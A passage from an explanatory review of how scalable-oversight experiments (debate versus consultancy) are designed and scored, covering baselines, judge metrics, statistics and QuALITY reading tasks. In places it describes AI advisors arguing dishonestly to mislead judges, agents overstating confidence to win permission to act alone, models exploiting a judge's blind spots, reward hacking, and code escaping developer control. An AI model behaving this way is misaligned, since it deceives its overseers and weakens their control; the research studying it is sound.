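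Roger gives a simple model in which open consultancy works better than debate. Let c_c be how convincing the best argument for the correct answer is, and c_i the same for the incorrect answer. Both vary randomly across questions with standard deviation σ, but c_c has mean ε and c_i has mean −ε, where ε is much smaller than σ. In a debate, the more convincing argument wins. The difference c_c − c_i has mean 2ε and standard deviation √2σ, so the truth wins with probability Φ(√2ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a tenth of σ, that is about 56 percent. An open consultant that can't predict the random part does best by always defending the truth, so it is right every time.

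Roger calls some of these assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that an argument is just as convincing when the opposing argument appears beside it. Akbir Khan, the lead author of the persuasion study, objected to this one because debate is supposed to work by letting the judge compare arguments. He said he could write plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert who saw only one might accept either. In a debate, that judge would have to choose between them. If false answers are as easy to defend as true ones, a dishonest open consultant can give the wrong answer every time, whereas assigned consultancy still gives 50 percent accuracy. Roger replied that anyone who knew they were in that situation should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI. He accepted that interaction between arguments often matters, but said experiments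 would have to show when and on which tasks.

Julian Michael, the first author of the study that introduced consultancy, explained the even split in a comment on Roger's post. If an ordinary model is right 90 percent of the time, a judge could score 90 percent by always deferring to it, without supervising anything. A judge in a standard debate, however, gets no hint about which answer the model would choose. Starting both conditions at 50 percent makes it easier to see how much information each protocol provides. Michael thought open consultancy should be compared with an open form of debate, in which the model also chooses its answer. Roger replied that assigned consultancy made sense to him for "debugging" debate, but that a paper about how to use untrusted experts should compare debate with the best available alternative.

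Kenton and colleagues ran a form of open consultancy without any training. They looked at the consultancies in which the assigned answer was the one the model would have given anyway, and scored the judge's verdict rather than the consultant's choice. On tasks with a hidden text, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in debate, but they did much worse when the consultant was wrong. They were also less accurate in those cases than in assigned consultancies where the consultant defended a wrong answer, perhaps because a capable model errs mostly on difficult questions.

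Roger was not surprised, because he sees open consultancy as a way to get a model to reveal what it believes, which can't catch the model's honest mistakes. Kenton and colleagues replied that they still wanted the judge's verdict because it is the feedback the consultant would receive in training. Roger most wanted researchers to train the consultant to be convincing and check whether it learned to defend answers it thought were wrong. They can't find this out from consultants that simply argue for what they believe.

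The dispute came up again in 2026, in the comments on a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal. In their setup, a proposer chooses an answer, and a critic works through the problem before deciding whether to agree. Their baseline was open consultancy. Michael accepted that this was more realistic, but thought the setup was closer to an elaborate grading system than to debate, since nobody had to defend a falsehood. For scalable oversight, he wanted to test advisors that work against the judge. The three researchers agreed that their version was collaborative and said they hoped to train models in both kinds of debate.

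A good reason to use open consultancy, in which a single advisor argues for the answer it believes, is that it resembles ordinary use. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a single advisor because a user usually reviews one model's answer. It also points out that the evidence of lower accuracy in consultancy comes from experiments that assign the advisor the wrong answer half the time. But a study that uses only open consultancy doesn't test whether the judge can withstand deception, which is the case that oversight researchers worry about most.

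Papers could make the choice less important by reporting how often judges accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones. In the invented experiment, judges in assigned consultancy accept 90 percent of right answers and reject 46 percent of wrong ones. If those rates hold and the advisor is right with probability p, the judge's accuracy is 0.90p + 0.46(1 − p). This reaches debate's 78 percent when p is about 0.73, so debate is the better choice only if the advisor is less reliable than that. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the rates change when the advisor chooses which answer to defend. The 82 percent in the table assumes that the advisor is right 88 percent of the time and that the judge rejects only 25 percent of its wrong answers.

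### Two arguments that don't meet

Double consultancy gives the judge a case for each answer instead of only one, but neither advisor prepares its case in response to the other's. If debate does no better, the judge may be benefiting only from comparing two arguments, and not from the exchange between the advisors.

Researchers at New York University used this baseline in their early work on training models to debate. They also used an intermediate version, in which the judge reads the two cases separately and the experimenters average its probabilities. In the example above, the judge gave the right answer 90 percent in one session and 20 percent in the other, where it gave the wrong answer 80 percent. The average for the right answer is 55 percent, so the combined verdict is right, although only one of the two separate verdicts was.

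The group built 16 debaters of varying skill from two open models, Llama 2 and Mixtral, to argue about stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained for the role, could not see. The judge was more accurate in debate than in two separate consultancies averaged together. But the group found no significant difference between debate and double consultancy, where the judge sees both consultants' speeches side by side. Judge accuracy also rose with advisor skill to almost the same degree in both. If the researchers had compared debate only with ordinary consultancy, they might have credited debate with a gain that came from showing the judge two speeches together.

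Each debater in their test gave one speech without seeing the other's, so it was not a fair test of rebuttal. Debaters differed from consultants only in their training, having learned to persuade a judge who would see both speeches rather than just one. The researchers expected any advantage of debate to appear in longer exchanges or with more capable models.

Elasky and colleagues tested the value of an exchange more directly by removing the rebuttals from their debates. Judges did about as well after reading just the proposer's answer and a single critique. In their setting, most of the benefit came from having a critic, and further rounds made the debates longer without a measurable gain.

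### The advisor's word and the expert ceiling

The simplest way to use an expert is to accept its answer. In the invented experiment, this gives 88 percent accuracy, ten points more than debate, because the judge in a debate rejects more of the expert's right answers than its wrong ones. Something similar can happen in real experiments with capable models. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the consultant model chose the right answer to 88 percent of the hidden-text questions and 84 percent of the text questions on which the judge saw everything.

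However, a supervisor can't know that an advisor is right 88 percent of the time without an answer key, and a cooperative model's record doesn't show what it would do if it had a reason to mislead. A protocol can therefore be useful even if it scores lower than simply trusting the advisor in tests where the advisors are cooperative. Researchers should still report the advisor's score so readers can tell whether the judge corrected the advisor or mostly agreed with it.

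Elasky et al. found an extreme case of agreement in which Claude Opus 4.5, judging Claude Opus 4.6 in open consultancy on abstract puzzles, accepted every answer. The judge's accuracy was therefore the same as the consultant's, 60.8 percent. Debate raised accuracy by about 11 points, so in that comparison it beat both open consultancy and trusting the consultant outright.

Comparing the judge with an expert ceiling shows how much the judge could still improve. Michael and colleagues estimated this ceiling by asking debaters, who had read the stories, whether the official answers were correct. The debaters called 10 percent of the questions fully ambiguous and thought the official answer to another 3 percent was wrong or probably wrong. Counting each ambiguous question as half right, the researchers put the ceiling at about 92.5 percent. On that estimate, a judge at 84 percent could gain about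 8.5 points, rather than the 16 that separate it from a perfect score.

In experiments that hide a text from the judge, the judge's score when it can read the text is another ceiling. Kenton and colleagues found that every judge model scored highest when it could read the text, so debate failed to convey some information that even the weak judge could have used. Science questions have no such text, and expert scores stop being a ceiling once the advisor knows more than the experts.

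### A team that had to beat both its members

In the 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a chat assistant had to do better than both people alone and the assistant alone. If they had beaten only the people, it might have been better to let the model answer alone, and if they had beaten only the model, it might have been better for people to answer without it. People with the assistant did better than both, by the margins given earlier, but those margins depend on how hard the researchers tried to get good answers from each side of the comparison.

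The researchers tried three ways of getting answers from the 52-billion-parameter model. Asked directly, it scored 57.2 percent on MMLU, the same as people without the assistant. Five worked examples raised this to 61.9 percent. For the strongest version, the researchers also had the model write out its reasoning 20 times and used the attempt that a second model, trained on human preferences, rated highest. That gave 65.6 percent. People with the assistant therefore outscored the model by 18 points under the first method and 10 under the last.

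Pooling people's answers has a similar effect. When the researchers combined the four participants' unaided MMLU answers, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 57.2 to 66 percent, which matched the best version of the model. Four people with the assistant reached 78 percent, and the fair comparison is with 66 percent rather than 57.2. On QuALITY, pooling barely helped the unaided group, which scored 50 percent under the time limit. The assisted group reached 86 percent.

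Excluding the strongest participant in each group also lowered the unaided baseline. Those two people scored 84 and 89 percent alone, well above the model's best score. Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63 percent on MMLU and 57 percent on QuALITY. Sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, so the researchers had a reason to exclude these two, but doing so also removed the participants the assistant was least likely to help.

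Participants completed the assisted sessions first, then the unaided ones on a different sample of questions. Any skill they gained should therefore have made the assistant look less useful. Within the assisted sessions, accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves, even though participants received feedback after each question.

The participants' notes suggest how they beat the model. They learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions before mentioning the question, so that an early wrong answer wouldn't influence them. Others presented each option as a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation in between, to see whether the model contradicted itself. On the stories, they asked for quotations and searched the text for them. The model supplied knowledge or speed, and the people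 checked its output. Kenton and colleagues compare this arrangement to open consultancy, because the assistant chose its own answers.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Even with a suitable baseline, the two conditions may differ in ways unrelated to debate, such as the order of the answers. If the right answer always comes first, a judge who always chooses the first answer scores 100 percent. Khan and colleagues recommend showing each debate twice with the answers swapped, which lowers that judge's score to 50 percent but doubles the number of judgements. Kenton and colleagues found that putting the answers in random order gave the same average accuracy as swapping them, although their judges often favoured one position.

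How long debaters take to write can also reveal the answer to the judge. Michael and colleagues showed the judge the two speeches only when both were ready, because they had noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write.

The judge should also get the same amount of text under each protocol, or one may win because it provides more information. Michael and colleagues allowed each debater 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotations, and doubled both limits for a lone consultant. This made the amount of text per round equal, but the judge decided when to stop, and human consultancies averaged four rounds compared with 2.7 for debates. Debate therefore won by ten points with less text. If consultancies had been shorter, that lead would have been much harder to interpret.

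Judges need a reason to try hard in both conditions. Bowman and colleagues paid at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers, and report that participants made a serious effort anyway. Michael and colleagues also paid by the hour, but ranked judges on a leaderboard. Judges scored more for putting a high probability on the right answer and lost a little for each extra round. Under this scoring, a judge who said "50 percent" at the start and stopped would have beaten the average judge in every condition except human debate. Judges in the other three conditions were right at least 74 percent of the time, but they lost more points through confident mistakes and long sessions than they gained.

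People also carry information from one session to the next. A judge who has followed a debate about a story knows part of its plot, so Michael and colleagues let each person judge only one question per story. They had less control over who took part and when. They began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy condition only in June, and the mix of participants changed over those months. Some of the difference between 84 and 74 percent could come from those changes, although they ran partial checks for this.

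Finally, the judge must not already know the answer. Fictional stories work well for human judges, whose opening probabilities near 50 percent confirm that they were mostly guessing before the debate. A language model may have seen the same stories in training, because they are in the public domain and freely available online. Michael and colleagues used only human judges and warn that a model might rely on its memory of the story instead of the debate. Testing the model on the questions without the story would reveal much of what it remembers, but could miss plot details that it recalls only after seeing a quotation in the debate.

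## Scoring the verdicts

Accuracy works well as a score when the judge chooses between one right and one wrong answer, because a judge who can't tell them apart scores about 50 percent. It works less well when the judge must accept or reject a single proposed answer. If most of the proposals are right, or most are wrong, a judge can score well above 50 percent by always giving the same verdict.

Suppose an advisor proposes 200 answers, of which 140 are right. Judge A accepts all 200. Judge B accepts 112 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones.

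| | Right, accepted (TP) | Right, rejected (FN) | Wrong, accepted (FP) | Wrong, rejected (TN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 140 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Judge B | 112 | 28 | 24 | 36 |

The abbreviations stand for true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. Judge A is correct 70 percent of the time and Judge B 74 percent, so their accuracy is nearly equal even though Judge A has not judged anything. Other measures show a much clearer difference between them.

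| Measure | In words | In symbols | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of verdicts that are correct | (TP + TN) / all | 70% | 74% |
| True acceptance rate | Share of right answers accepted | TP / (TP + FN) | 100% | 80% |
| False acceptance rate | Share of wrong answers accepted | FP / (FP + TN) | 100% | 40% |
| Youden's J | True minus false acceptance rate | TP / (TP + FN) − FP / (FP + TN) | 0 | 0.40 |
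| F1, right answers | Balance of two shares: accepted answers that are right, and right answers accepted | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| F1, wrong answers | The same for rejected and wrong answers | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 0 | 0.58 |
| Macro-F1 | Average of the two F1 scores | (F1 right + F1 wrong) / 2 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Matthews correlation | Correlation between verdict and truth | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)) | undefined | 0.39 |

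The F1 score for right answers puts Judge A slightly ahead because its formula leaves out the wrong answers that a judge rejects. Macro-F1 corrects this by averaging the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. The Matthews correlation is undefined for Judge A because the formula divides by zero when a judge never rejects an answer. Researchers usually treat the result as 0.

J has a useful practical meaning, which Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, derive. If a share x of a model's answers is right, the judge accepts a share

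y = (true acceptance rate) × x + (false acceptance rate) × (1 − x)

so when x changes, y changes by J times as much. Suppose developers improve a model from 60 to 70 percent right answers. Judge B's acceptances rise only from 64 to 68 percent, which is 0.4 of the real improvement, and Judge A's don't change at all. The derivation assumes that the judge's two rates are the same for both models. A model trained against the judge may break that assumption by learning which mistakes the judge misses. The false acceptance rate then rises, and the judge accepts more answers even if fewer are right.

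### When right answers are rare

If only 60 of the 200 answers are right and Judge B's two rates stay the same, Judge B accepts 48 right answers and 56 wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right, called *precision*, falls from 82 percent to 46 percent, although the judge is just as good at telling right from wrong as before. Accuracy falls to 66 percent, which is worse than the 70 percent a judge would get by rejecting everything.

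J is still 0.40, while macro-F1 falls to 0.65 and the Matthews correlation to 0.37. Statisticians disagree about whether a measure should change in this situation. Collot and colleagues want one that doesn't, because they use it to choose a judge who will later assess models with different error rates. They recommend *balanced accuracy*, which is (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges exactly as J does. In 75 percent of 100,000 simulated contests between three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked models best, compared with 71 percent for macro-F1 and 67.5 percent for accuracy. However, the simulated judges' error rates were drawn evenly from 0 to 100 percent, so many of the judges were worse than guessing.

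Chicco and Jurman prefer the Matthews correlation in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (2020) because it is high only when all four counts are good. They extended the argument with Tötsch in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (2021). If only 5 percent of answers were right, Judge B's J would still be 0.40, but nine in ten of the answers it accepted would be wrong, and the Matthews correlation would fall to 0.18. There is good reason to use J to compare judges across datasets, but anyone about to act on the accepted answers needs to know the precision.

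No single number can replace the two acceptance rates. A judge who accepts 45 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones also has a J of 0.40. If 30 percent of all answers are right, 79 percent of the answers this judge accepts would be right, compared with 46 percent for Judge B. The stricter judge would probably be better for training, where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

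Readers also have to check the denominator of a published error rate. Elasky and colleagues report that debate cut the "false positive rate" by 7 to 10 points. They use the term to mean wrong answers accepted as a share of all verdicts. In their debates between copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, this rate was 8.3 percent (10 of 120 verdicts). Only 45 of the 120 answers were wrong, so the judge accepted 22 percent of the wrong answers.

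### Scoring confidence

An "accept" counts the same whether the judge was 51 or 99 percent sure. If judges give probabilities instead, experimenters can score those. Let p be the probability the judge gives to the correct verdict. In its simplest form, the Brier score is (1 − p)², and the log score is −ln p. Lower is better for both.

| Probability on the correct verdict | Brier score | Log score |
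|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |

Under both rules, judges do best on average by reporting what they believe. If a judge thinks an answer is 70 percent likely to be right and reports r, the expected Brier score is 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r², which equals (r − 0.7)² + 0.21 and is lowest when r is 0.7. This holds only if nothing else depends on the report. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) models an AI agent whose stated confidence also affects whether it gets permission to act alone. If greater stated confidence makes permission more likely, the agent does best by overstating its confidence. A judge who could improve their reputation by sounding sure would have the same incentive.

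The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A judge who is right 80 percent of the time but always claims to be 99 percent sure gets an average Brier score of 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 for saying "50 percent" every time. The same judge's average log score is 0.93, which is worse than the 0.69 for saying "50 percent" every time.

*Calibration* means that stated probabilities match how often answers are right, so 80 percent of the answers a judge calls 80 percent likely are right. The pooled answers in Bowman and colleagues' study were not calibrated at the highest level of confidence. Calibration alone isn't enough, however. A judge who gave each of the 200 answers in the first example a 70 percent chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated but no more useful than Judge A. That judge's Brier score would be 0.21, worse than the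 0.18 Judge B would get by correctly giving every accepted answer an 82 percent chance of being right and every rejected answer a 44 percent chance.

Experimenters sometimes report accuracy among confident verdicts only. Suppose a judge is at least 90 percent sure about 80 of 200 answers and gets 76 of those right, then gets 72 of the other 120 right. Overall accuracy is 74 percent, but accuracy among the confident verdicts is 95 percent. The second figure is useful if a supervisor can act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert. Experimenters should report it with the share of verdicts it covers, here 40 percent, because a judge can raise it by being confident less often. They can also easily inflate it by choosing the confidence threshold after seeing the results.

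### Performance gap recovered

Researchers often want to say how much of the possible improvement a protocol achieved. *Performance gap recovered* is

(protocol score − baseline score) / (ceiling score − baseline score)

In the invented experiment from the previous section, debate scored 78 percent, the unaided judge 66 and the experts 92, so debate recovered 12 of the 26 points between the unaided judge and the experts, or 46 percent of the gap. With chance as the baseline, the same debates recovered 67 percent of the gap. With open consultancy as the baseline, which scored 82 percent, they recovered minus 40 percent.

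The measure becomes unstable when the baseline is close to the ceiling. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with debate recovered 45 percent of the gap. The debate-trained model's accuracy on mathematics problems peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for training with an AI judge and no critic. The ceiling, from training on the correct answers, was 77.3 percent, so debate added 2.1 points out of a possible 4.7. The same gain would be 57 percent of the gap if the ceiling were one point lower, and 37 percent if it were one point higher. An error of that size is quite possible because the ceiling came from a single training run. The paper rightly also states the gain in points and calls it small.

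### Agent score difference

The measures so far describe how well the judge does. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that oversight research should measure what the advisor gains by being honest. If developers train an advisor to win the judge's agreement, it will learn to tell the truth only if the truth wins more agreement than a lie. They call their measure the *agent score difference*, where "agent" means the advisor:

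ASD = log p_T − log p_F

p_T is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the advisor has argued for it, and p_F is the same for the false answer. They come from separate sessions, so they needn't add up to 1. If p_T is 0.8 and p_F is 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A negative difference would mean that the advisor is more convincing when it lies.

Their main argument against accuracy is close to Michael's point that a judge can score well by always deferring to a good model, a protocol they call OpenTrust. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the advisor, OpenTrust would score more than 90 percent on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems. It would beat any protocol in accuracy if that protocol had a weak judge who sometimes overruled a strong advisor. But its agent score difference is log 1 − log 1 = 0, because the judge would believe a lie as readily as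 the truth.

The OpenTrust judge is Judge A with a better advisor, and its J is also zero. To avoid infinite values, Sudhir and colleagues in practice use a version of their measure based on the Brier score, and its formula simplifies to 2(p_T − p_F). If the judge only accepts or rejects, the average p_T is the true acceptance rate and the average p_F is the false acceptance rate, so this version equals twice J. Unlike J, the measure accounts for the judge's confidence. It also requires experimenters to make the advisor argue for both answers to every question, so the result doesn't depend on how often today's models choose the right one.

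When identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge sees the same transcript whichever debater we call the advisor. So p_F = 1 − p_T, and the agent score difference carries the same information as the judge's score. The two measures carry different information when researchers compare debate with protocols that have only one advisor. Sudhir and colleagues made this comparison on 100 of the mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

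| Protocol | Agent score difference | Expected judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | −0.16 to −0.14 |
| Judge unaided | 1.24 | −0.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 | −0.34 |
| Consultancy, with questions (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | −0.63 to −0.55 |

The expected judge score is a Brier score with the sign reversed, so values nearer zero are better. Both columns rank the four kinds of protocol in the same order, so the new measure did not overturn any ranking in this experiment. This agreement follows partly from how Sudhir and colleagues calculated the expected judge score. They assumed that an advisor tells the truth more often when doing so earns it a higher score, with probability e^ASD / (1 + e^ASD). That is about 80 percent for a difference of 1.4, as in debate, and 58 percent for 0.33, as in consultancy. The case for a different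 ranking therefore rests on OpenTrust, a convincing thought experiment.

The agent score difference has weaknesses too. The log version depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a judge who gives a truthful advisor 2 percent and a liar 1 percent produces a difference of 0.69, more than twice that of a judge who gives them 80 and 60 percent. The first judge does give advisors a stronger incentive to be honest, but its verdicts would be of little use. The measure also relies on models that are dishonest only when instructed to be. It is also an average, and Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well, since a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge could let an AI system copy itself out of its developers' control.

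### Counting flaws

Other research on AI assistance has tested whether people find more flaws with help, which is different from whether they reach the right verdict. Elasky and colleagues trace this work to two papers from OpenAI. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs*, found the same for computer code, but the critics also reported problems that did not exist.

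Suppose a program has eight known bugs, and a critic makes ten objections, six of which identify real bugs. The critic has found 75 percent of the bugs, and 60 percent of its objections are sound. Both figures are needed, because a critic that objected to every line would find every bug, but most of its objections would be wrong. Neither figure shows what the judge decided. One real bug is enough to reject the program, so a judge who learned of one bug would reach the same correct verdict as a judge who learned of six. If somebody then has to repair the program, the number of bugs found is more informative than the judge's accuracy.

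A judge can also get credit for a correct verdict without finding the flaw in an answer. Elasky and colleagues had a language model review how their judges reached correct verdicts. The reviewer called some correct rejections lucky, meaning that the judge hadn't done the work to justify them. For the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, the share was 30 to 75 percent, depending on the protocol. Nobody checked the reviewer against human readers, so the exact percentages are doubtful. The same thing happens with right answers. In one of their trial debates about mathematics, a critic accepted the crucial step of a solution without checking it, and the final answer happened to be right.

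Counting flaws requires knowing where they are, and no list of flaws in a long piece of work is sure to be complete. An objection that isn't on the list may be false, or it may be a real flaw that the experts missed. Counts are also hard to compare across models. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but that their own outputs were harder to criticise, so a critic might find fewer flaws in a larger model's work because there are fewer or because they are harder to find.

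### How far to trust a score

Judge B was correct on 148 of 200 answers, but on another 200 the score would be somewhat different. The usual estimate of that uncertainty, for a proportion p from n verdicts, is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

which gives 74 percent plus or minus six points. Over many repeated experiments, intervals calculated this way would contain the true figure about 95 percent of the time.

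This formula breaks down for small samples and extreme scores. In the first NYU pilot, judges were right in ten of ten consultancies, for which it gives 100 percent plus or minus nothing. The Wilson interval is better. With z = 1.96, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95 percent Wilson confidence interval for ten out of ten is 72 to 100 percent. For the eight out of ten in the same pilot's debates, it is 49 to 94 percent.

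The false acceptance rate is less certain than accuracy because it depends only on the wrong answers. Judge B accepted 24 of 60 wrong answers, or 40 percent, with a Wilson interval of 29 to 53 percent.

#### Changed verdicts

When two protocols use the same questions, the questions on which both verdicts were right or both were wrong say nothing about which protocol is better. A paired test looks only at the rest. If b verdicts went from wrong to right and c from right to wrong, then

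z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction would be unlikely if the changes were as random as coin tosses. The standard name for this is McNemar's test. Compared with Judge A, Judge B gets 36 more answers right by rejecting wrong ones and 28 wrong by rejecting right ones, so z = 8/√64 = 1. The four-point difference in accuracy could easily be luck. Yet Judge B's J of 0.40 has an interval from about 0.26 to 0.54, which is far from Judge A's zero. The same 200 verdicts are weak evidence of higher accuracy and strong evidence that Judge B can tell right from wrong.

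Counting verdict changes by direction can reveal an effect that accuracy misses. When Elasky and colleagues added rebuttals to debates judged by Qwen3-4B, the judge went from rejecting to accepting on 104 questions and from accepting to rejecting on 28. Despite this strong shift towards acceptance, the error rate on the 988 questions changed by only 0.2 points, because the rebuttals corrected about as many verdicts as they made wrong.

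#### Verdicts that are not independent

All these formulas assume that the verdicts are independent. But five people judging the same misleading question may all make the same mistake, and one careless judge can lower the score on many questions. If n verdicts fall into equal groups of m, with correlation ρ within each group, the effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). Suppose five judges each answer the same 40 questions, and verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.3. The effective sample size falls from 200 to about 91, and the interval around a score of 74 percent widens from ±6 to ±9 percentage points. Correlation within each judge's verdicts would widen it further.

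Treating repeated judgments as independent is just as serious a problem with model judges, because it is so easy to ask them the same question again. Kenton and colleagues (2026) report a 99.87 percent probability that debate had the higher peak accuracy, but they warn that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

Elasky and colleagues used *bootstrapping* to account for the variation between questions. They drew a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, kept all the verdicts on each question together, and recalculated the difference between the protocols. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. With human judges, experimenters also need to resample the judges, or use a statistical model with separate terms for judge and question. An experiment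 with one model as judge can't estimate how much judges vary, however many questions it uses.

Experimenters who test many protocols will also get some positive results by chance. With 30 comparisons and the usual 5 percent threshold, one or two would look significant even if no protocol made any difference. Elasky and colleagues made about 30 comparisons. Their three main gains from debate remained significant after a standard correction (Holm's) for the five comparisons in that group.

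#### How many verdicts are enough

To compare two protocols on separate sets of questions, the number of verdicts needed for each is roughly

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true accuracies. The 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the 5 percent threshold. If both protocols use the same questions and a share d of verdicts changes between right and wrong, the number of questions is roughly 7.85 × d / (p₂ − p₁)². The table assumes that the weaker protocol scores 70 percent.

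| Design | To detect a 5-point gain | To detect a 15-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions | 1,250 verdicts per protocol | 120 verdicts per protocol |
| Separate questions, five judges on each, correlation 0.3 | 2,750 verdicts per protocol | 260 verdicts per protocol |
| Same questions, 20% of verdicts change | 630 questions | 70 questions |

The paired design suits model judges, which can judge the same question twice with no memory of the first time. People would remember the question, so a paired experiment with human judges needs different people for the two protocols, and differences between those people add noise.

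Human studies can rarely collect enough verdicts to detect a five-point gain. With 100 independent verdicts per protocol, an experiment would reliably detect a gain over 70 percent only if it were at least about 16 points. Comparing judges with a fixed benchmark takes fewer people than comparing two groups. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 participants to test whether people assisted by a model would be more accurate than the model alone. They calculated that this sample would give them an 85 percent chance of detecting an advantage of a fifth of a standard deviation.

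A non-significant result is hard to interpret without knowing how large an effect the experiment could have detected. For the two pairs of models in which debate did not help, Elasky and colleagues calculated that they would probably have detected a gain of three to five points in macro-F1. A large benefit is therefore unlikely for those pairs, but a small one is still possible.

Measuring false acceptance requires even more verdicts. Experimenters need about 150 wrong answers per protocol to detect a fall in the false acceptance rate from 40 to 25 percent. If 70 percent of the proposed answers are right, they need about 500 verdicts per protocol to include that many wrong ones.

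## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the source text

Much of the evidence that debate helps people judge comes from multiple-choice questions about old science fiction stories in the *QuALITY* dataset (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). People who had read a whole text wrote the questions, and readers under a tight time limit could answer only half of them, so skimming or searching for a keyword often isn't enough.

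Debate researchers use the hardest of these questions. Michael and colleagues kept those that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that every reader with unlimited time got right. They dropped any that needed only a sentence or two of context. Of the four options, they kept the right answer and the wrong answer that readers most often called the best distractor. The advisors read the story, but the judge sees only the question, the two answers and whatever the advisors choose to reveal.

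Because the judge cannot see the story, a dishonest advisor could easily make up a version in which the wrong answer is right. The experimenters therefore use software to verify quotations. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the program looks for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. It marks matching quotations as verified, and the judge is told to trust only those. A match proves only that the words are in the story, so an advisor can still mislead the judge with a genuine quotation.

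### One question from start to finish

Michael and colleagues published transcripts for one question under several protocols. They chose it because debate worked and consultancy didn't, so it illustrates the difference without showing how common it is. In the story, "The Cool War", a Russian spy called Pashkov and an American colonel each have surgery to look like the other. The question is why Pashkov sold small arms to some Cubans. The right answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

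The judge began with 50 percent confidence in each answer. The two human debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's. The honest debater quoted a report that two Cuban agents were under arrest after a store of small arms was discovered, and that they blamed "a fat little Russian" for framing them. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

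The judge moved to 70 percent on the wrong answer, complaining that the honest debater's evidence didn't mention arms, and asked who the fat Russian was and why an ambulance had come up. The honest debater replied that the quotation did mention arms, quoted Pashkov describing himself as short and fat, and explained that Pashkov needed the ambulance to change places with the colonel. The opponent quoted more text about the arms sale and argued that Russia and Cuba were allies against the United States. The judge then put 60 percent on the right answer and asked for evidence of the framing.

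In the last round, the honest debater quoted two passages, one in which Pashkov leaves in a stolen car an invoice he had taken from the Cubans, and one in which an official describes finding it. The dishonest debater used the turn to quote the sale again, as the judge had requested. The judge ended the debate 99 percent confident in the right answer, noting that nobody had contested the honest debater's evidence.

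In the consultancy, a different judge faced one human consultant, who defended the wrong answer with the same line about a disturbance. The judge asked for the beginning and end of the story, and for any evidence that someone defending the other answer would use. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but left out their claim that a Russian had framed them, and quoted Pashkov pocketing the invoice but not what he did with it. After eleven speeches, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60 percent confidence, suspecting that the consultant might be hiding something. The decisive passage was only a sentence long, but the judge couldn't ask for it without knowing it existed.

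### Arguments that did not help

The first two experiments with written arguments about these stories found no benefit. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for assigned answers, about half of which were wrong. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three snippets from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

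The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Unlike the judges in later experiments, they could open the story, but only for 90 seconds. Some saw only the story, some also saw the snippets for both answers, and some saw the arguments as well. Three workers judged each question. Accuracy was lowest with the story alone and highest with the story and snippets. Adding the arguments did not clearly improve it. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments, but these workers were no more or less accurate than the others.

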